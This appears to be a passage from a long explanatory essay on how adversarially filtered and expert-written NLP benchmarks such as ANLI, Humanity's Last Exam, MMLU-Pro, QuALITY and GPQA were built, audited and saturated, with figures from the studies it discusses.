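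Bowman was also concerned about what he called underclaiming, in which researchers give an unjustifiably poor picture of what current systems can do. In *Dynabench*, for example, Kiela and colleagues noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was barely above chance on ANLI, and took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance. A test made entirely of other models' failures was poor evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may have been right. Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous even when it discourages the use of bad systems. Companies that see their systems outperform researchers' assessments may ignore the researchers' other warnings, and governments may start preparing too late for the effects of systems that work very well, from mass unemployment to catastrophic risks.

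His claim that these tests cannot measure relative performance goes beyond the evidence. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher after filtering, and the largest DeBERTa models led on ANLI's harder rounds. The tests were unreliable for comparing models of similar ability, for models related to the adversary, and when scores fell to near chance. No one had shown that the fault couldn't be fixed, since each filter in the 2021 study used a single adversary.

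Kiela and colleagues, who defended the method, had already recommended using several models with different architectures as adversaries, and had begun a fourth round of inference data with two such models. They also advised scoring models on every past round and on good static test sets, so that a model could not benefit from forgetting old skills. They conceded that it was a "very valid criticism" that no set of current models can stand in for future ones. Mixing in ordinary items answers Bowman's point about absolute scores, but only because those items were not chosen for defeating a model.

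Bowman preferred to build hard tests slowly, by deciding which language phenomena matter, hiring careful workers to write a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly. He argued that such tests can be small because pretrained models no longer need a large training set with every benchmark. Adversarial collection could still help find phenomena worth testing, and the adversary could be a person who lacks the knowledge to answer, as in the group's QuALITY dataset.

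### Humanity's Last Exam

Later benchmark builders kept using models to screen questions. The most prominent example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from contributors around the world. A short-answer question advanced only if every model on a panel of frontier systems got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screen and advanced to human review. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

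This process combines a strong adversary with a light check of the answers, which is risky according to the calculation above. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disputed about 18% of a biology, chemistry and health subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The estimate for the whole public set was 15.4%. The organizers also launched HLE-Rolling, a version that they can keep correcting.

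Later audits found more problems. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 items as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation. On the items where the question or answer changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped to check the repairs, which may have tilted some new answers towards what models tend to give.

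Estimates of the error rate in physics benchmarks vary widely. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical answers to 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports benchmark errors in 86 of 202 questions, and says that removing them raised the score of GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, from 47% to 79%. Some of that rise is automatic, because the audit looked for errors only among answers that the grader had rejected. Any question where the model's answer matched a wrong key would have stayed in.

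The faulty items distorted the ranking much less than the absolute scores. Across the full set, all seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give scores gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, and no two swapped places. This fits the evidence from 2021 quite well, since the absolute scores were badly off but the comparison between clearly different models still held.

The exam has also become much easier for models. At launch the best score was 8.3%, from OpenAI's o1, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The first score was low partly by design, because o1 was one of the models used to screen the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* now lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4%. If roughly 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver would score only about 85%, which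 leaves about 24 points of possible improvement rather than 39.

### The models that filtered MMLU-Pro

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Its builders filtered the questions using several models as adversaries, much as the defenders had recommended. They dropped every question that more than four of the eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest.

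A model's own vote can only lower its score under such a rule. The vote matters when the other panel members are split exactly at the threshold, because the question then stays if the model fails it and goes if the model passes. Li measured the loss by simulating random panels on archived results. On MMLU, a panel member lost 6.5 points with eight members and 1.0 point with 64. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the loss fell from 4.1 points with eight members to 0.4 with 96.

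Five of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro had stored MMLU results. Relative to their scores on all the MMLU questions, these five did 1.68 points worse on the questions MMLU-Pro kept than comparable models that weren't used in the filtering. Among the five, Meta's Llama-2-13b lost 5.4 points by this measure, while Yi-6B gained about one.

Li then compared every pair among 75 models, made up of the five filter models and 70 unrelated ones. The kept questions flipped the order of 261 of the 2,775 pairs, while random sets of the same size flipped 16 to 39. Nearly all of the flips involved models that scored close to chance. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs flipped, no more than random sets would give. The alternative explanation from Phang and colleagues, noise near chance, therefore fits this case well. BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset whose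 builders chose questions partly because models failed them, also reordered models no more than random subsets did.

The exception was the Llama-2 family, which held four of the panel's eight votes. Li added 79 models that had not voted but were descended from the filter models. Among these, 36 pairs showed a statistically clear reversal, and in every one the model that lost its lead was a descendant of Llama-2. Li describes the analysis as exploratory and could not separate the effect of the panel's choices from that of the later human review, but the direction matches what happened to RoBERTa on ANLI.

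Using several adversaries therefore fixes part of the problem. Larger panels reduced the penalty from a model's own vote, but in the simulations they did not reduce the extra penalty from having related models on the panel, which stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU. Spreading the panel across model families helped the overrepresented family on BigCodeBench by about two-thirds of a point. Li did not test whether this spreading makes the whole ranking more accurate.

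## 2021–2022: What makes a reading comprehension question hard

A benchmark builder can try to get harder questions from the people who write them, instead of screening questions with a model. Between 2021 and 2023, the NYU group and its collaborators experimented with how they trained writers, which texts they gave them and what they rewarded, mostly for multiple-choice reading comprehension.

### Training the writers

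Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four groups and collected about 1,500 questions from each group. Every worker read passages and wrote two questions per passage, each with four answer options. The baseline group did nothing else. The justification group also explained in a few sentences how to reach each answer and what made the question challenging.

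The remaining two groups took a tutorial, and the better workers went on to three practice rounds. They received feedback after each round, and the weakest fifth dropped out. In the expert group, three researchers graded the questions on clarity, creativity, how much reading they required, and whether the wrong options were tempting. In the crowd group, the best workers took over the grading after the first round.

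Ten people then answered each of 500 randomly chosen questions per group. Some of their votes set the answer key, and the rest measured human accuracy. The table gives the human–model gap (human accuracy minus model accuracy) for RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on RACE, a set of school exam questions, and for UnifiedQA, a stronger model trained on 15 question-answering datasets. Figures in brackets cover all sampled questions that passed basic checks, and the others cover questions that everyone answered the same way.

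| Group | Cost per question | Unanimous questions | Gap for RoBERTa | Gap for UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 340 of 482 | 7.0 (8.7) | 2.9 (3.3) |
| Justification | $2.00 | 307 of 471 | 5.5 (8.9) | 2.9 (4.7) |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 277 of 472 | 9.7 (11.3) | 1.4 (4.3) |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 271 of 464 | 13.9 (12.2) | 6.7 (3.0) |

Expert feedback doubled RoBERTa's gap on the unanimous questions. Written justifications did not help, probably because workers had no reason to take them seriously. In a sample of 100, nearly half were copies or near-copies of others, and almost all of those were empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Crowd grading worked less well than expert grading and was much less consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts reached 0.65 and the crowdworkers 0.33.

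Nangia and colleagues relied mainly on the unanimous questions because a model that misses a disputed question may not have made a mistake. But this excludes more of the expert group's questions than the baseline's. On the full sample, the gap between human accuracy and UnifiedQA's was no larger for the expert group than for the baseline, since both accuracies fell by about the same amount. Even on the unanimous questions, UnifiedQA made only about 20 errors on the expert group's 271 questions and 13 on the baseline's 340, a difference close to what chance could produce.

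Out of 500 sampled questions, about 27 from the baseline group and 40 from the expert group, or about half again as many, received unanimous votes and were too hard for RoBERTa. Each such question cost about $100 in either group, including the writers' pay, the training, the experts' time and ten votes to check every question. A larger dataset would spread the cost of training over more questions, and the expert group's cost per such question could fall towards $70.

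About 15% of the expert group's questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% in the baseline group. The expert group's answers were longer, though, averaging 9.1 words instead of 3.7, and more of them rephrased the passage instead of copying from it. Nangia and colleagues suspected that most of the added difficulty came from subtle answer options. The options also contained fewer clues to the right answer. With the question removed, RoBERTa still picked it 70% of the time in the baseline group, but only 52% in the expert group.

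None of the four groups produced questions as hard as those in two existing datasets, Cosmos QA and QuAIL, according to an item response analysis with 90 models. Writers for both datasets had instructions on what kind of reasoning to target, while the trial left the type of question open. The datasets also used different kinds of text, so the trial could not show which of these differences mattered.

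### Do harder passages give harder questions?

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) directly tested how a passage affects the difficulty of the questions written about it. They expected dense, complicated passages to lead to harder questions, and thought a children's story might give a question writer too little material.

Forty-nine crowdworkers who had passed a reading test and a writing test wrote 4,340 questions, 620 on each of seven kinds of passage. The team accepted half of the questions as written. For the other half, workers wrote against an adversary, UnifiedQA, and earned an extra $1.00 for each question it got wrong. After three unsuccessful attempts, a worker could submit the question anyway.

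Difficulty was the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight other models, four versions of RoBERTa and four of DeBERTa. Five people answered each question. The table covers the two-thirds of questions on which two of them, chosen at random, both agreed with the writer's answer. Human accuracy was based on the other three people's votes.

| Passages | People | Average of eight models | Gap | Gap, written normally | Gap, written against UnifiedQA |
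|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories (MCTest) | 95.8% | 74.7% | 21.1 | 13.5 | 28.3 |
| School exams (RACE) | 94.9% | 76.1% | 18.8 | 10.8 | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4% | 78.6% | 15.8 | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| Graduate and law school admission exams (ReClor) | 93.2% | 78.5% | 14.8 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Fiction from Project Gutenberg | 90.3% | 78.4% | 11.9 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5% | 80.2% | 11.2 | 3.4 | 19.7 |
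| Slate magazine articles | 91.8% | 80.8% | 11.0 | 3.8 | 19.1 |

Children's stories gave the largest gap. In one story, a boy called Tony is thrown a surprise party by his parents, and the question is who invited whom. The vocabulary is simple, but the four options differ only in which people they put in each role, so a reader has to keep track of the characters.

Measures of how hard a passage is to read had almost no relation to the gap. The correlation was 0.01 for passage length, 0.02 for average word frequency, and below 0.01 for surprisal, which measures how unexpected a text's words and grammar are. It was −0.08 for the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the school grade needed to read a text. With thousands of questions, that correlation is too large to be chance, but it explains less than 1% of the variation, and its sign is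 the opposite of what the team expected.

These correlations are probably somewhat too low, because each question's gap depends on only three people and eight closely related models, and noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero. But even if the true correlation for grade level were twice as large, grade level would explain less than 3% of the variation.

Sugawara and colleagues concluded that benchmark builders should choose varied passages but that passage difficulty "need not be a priority". The evidence supports this well if difficulty means readability. Their broader claim, that the source of a passage does not significantly affect difficulty either, is harder to accept. The gap between human and model accuracy nearly doubles from Slate to the children's stories, which is unlikely to be due to chance with about 400 questions per source. Among normally written questions, the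 largest gap is four times the smallest.

The gap between people and models is ten points smaller on Slate than on the children's stories, because people do four points worse on Slate and models do six points better. A hard passage can therefore shrink the gap by confusing people, even if models do no better on it.

The three sources with the largest gaps among normally written questions were MCTest, ReClor and RACE, all of which come from reading tests or exams. The team took the other four kinds of passage from longer books and articles. A self-contained text may make it easier to write a subtle question that people still answer reliably. This is a pattern seen after the fact in only seven sources, so it would need a separate test. The eight models also came from two families and were small by later standards, so the order of the sources may differ for current models.

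### Kinds of question, and what the adversary added

Question type was a better guide to difficulty. The team labelled 980 questions by hand and compared easy ones, where the gap between human and model accuracy was at most 20 points, with hard ones, where it was at least 40. Questions that required arithmetic, logic, or reasoning about space or time were more common among the hard ones. One hard question was how old Mary Shelley was when she died, and another was which new fact would weaken an argument about bronze-making in ancient Greece. When the team measured difficulty by human accuracy alone, no type was significantly harder than the others, so these weaknesses were specific to the models.

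The source of a passage influenced what workers asked about it. Admission exams and Slate articles led to more questions about logic, and stories led to more questions about time and place. Opinionated or subjective texts led to questions about the author's attitude or the main point, which were rare for Wikipedia articles. This is a good reason to mix sources in a benchmark meant to cover several skills, whatever their effect on difficulty.

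Writing questions to fool UnifiedQA made them harder, but mostly for UnifiedQA. Its accuracy on high-agreement questions fell by 47 points, from 75.9% to 29.0%, while the other eight models' average accuracy fell by 15 points, from 85.2% to 70.5%.

The adversary also narrowed the range of questions. Workers wrote more generic questions and more that began with "how many", presumably because they learned that these often fooled the model. On admission exams, the adversary widened the gap by only five points, partly because people's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 88.8%. Some of the questions that fooled UnifiedQA there must have been unclear or very hard for anyone.

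### Using people as the filter

For *QuALITY*, a dataset about much longer texts, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) rewarded writers for questions that people in a hurry got wrong. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write questions about stories and articles averaging roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most models of the time could process at once.

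Five people then tried each question under time pressure. They read the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Other people read the whole text without a time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong while most of the careful readers agreed on the answer. The writer got a bonus for each hard question. Half of the 6,737 questions in the final dataset met this standard. The whole process cost $9.10 per question, including questions the team later discarded.

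Pang and colleagues had considered using a model as the adversary, but models did so badly on these texts that the writers would have learned little from their errors. The team also wanted the test to be usable for a full range of models. Filtering questions with hurried human readers does not lower any particular model's score, because the readers are not among the systems being ranked. But the filter is useful only if questions that are hard for a hurried person are also hard for a model.

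The hard half of QuALITY's questions was harder for both models and people. The best model scored 55.4% overall and 46.7% on the hard half, compared with 93.5% and 89.1% for people. Part of the reason may be that the filter used to select the hard half left out questions with guessable answers. When the best model was given only the question and its options, without the text, it scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard half.

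The source of the text affected hurried readers more than it had affected models in the seven-source study. About 55% of questions on Gutenberg stories were hard by this standard, compared with 40% on Slate articles and 26% on other non-fiction. Gutenberg and Slate had been less than a point apart in that study.

By mid-2022 the best scores had risen to 62.3% overall and 54.7% on the hard half, as Pang (2022) reported in conference slides. Recent figures are less certain because NYU MLL last updated its official leaderboard in September 2024. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists 87.6% on the test set and 76.2% on the hard questions. It may not include the strongest current models, so these scores are best treated as a lower bound. By these figures, people would still be 6 points ahead overall and 13 points ahead on the hard half.

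GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein, Bowman and others published in November 2023, applied the same idea to expert knowledge. It replaced the hurried readers with skilled people from outside the field who could search the web. They got 34% right, compared with 65% for people with doctorates in the subject, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

Leaderboards usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, questions were chosen if the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This largely fixes the human scores in advance, at close to 100% for the experts and no more than a third for the non-experts. The gap between human and model scores on this subset is therefore not very informative, though comparisons between models are still fair.

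*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on GPQA at its release was 38.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-4, and that xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87.7% by late 2025. In September 2026, Vals AI ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%. The top ten models were within 2.3 points of each other, a difference of four or five questions, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis lists a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *RIP classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but considers it clearly saturated. GPQA had separated leading models for about two years, starting from scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

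### Which benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues looked for design choices that go with slower saturation in 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, ANLI, QuALITY and GPQA. They gave each benchmark a saturation score based on the best model's accuracy, $s_1$, the fifth-best model's, $s_5$, and the number of items, $n$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

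$R$ compares the spread in the top five models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. If the spread is small relative to the uncertainty, $S$ is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an $S$ of at least 0.7, which the team counted as high saturation. $S$ can be high even when the top models are well short of a perfect score. LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, had an $S$ of 0.99, although its leading models got only about 79%.

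The usual formula for uncertainty divides by $n$. The team used $\sqrt{n}$ instead so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the analysis, but this treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. For GPQA Diamond in late 2025, with $s_1 = 0.877$, $s_5 = 0.829$ and $n = 198$, the team's formula gives 0.88, which is high, while dividing by $n$ gives 0.16, which is low. When the team divided by $n$ for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

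The age of a benchmark and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more items reduce uncertainty and lower $S$. Age had a modest effect. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own.

Keeping the test answers private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks did so, too few to rule out a benefit. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not help either. That comparison was stronger because it set 31 benchmarks against 28 of similar age.

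Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. This fits the 2021 trial, in which expert feedback made questions harder and crowd feedback had much less effect. Akhtar and colleagues are cautious about the result because the crowdsourced benchmarks in their sample were older on average, which makes the effects of age and authorship hard to separate. Expert-built benchmarks can also become saturated. With the September 2026 scores from Vals AI, the same formula puts GPQA Diamond at 0.97.
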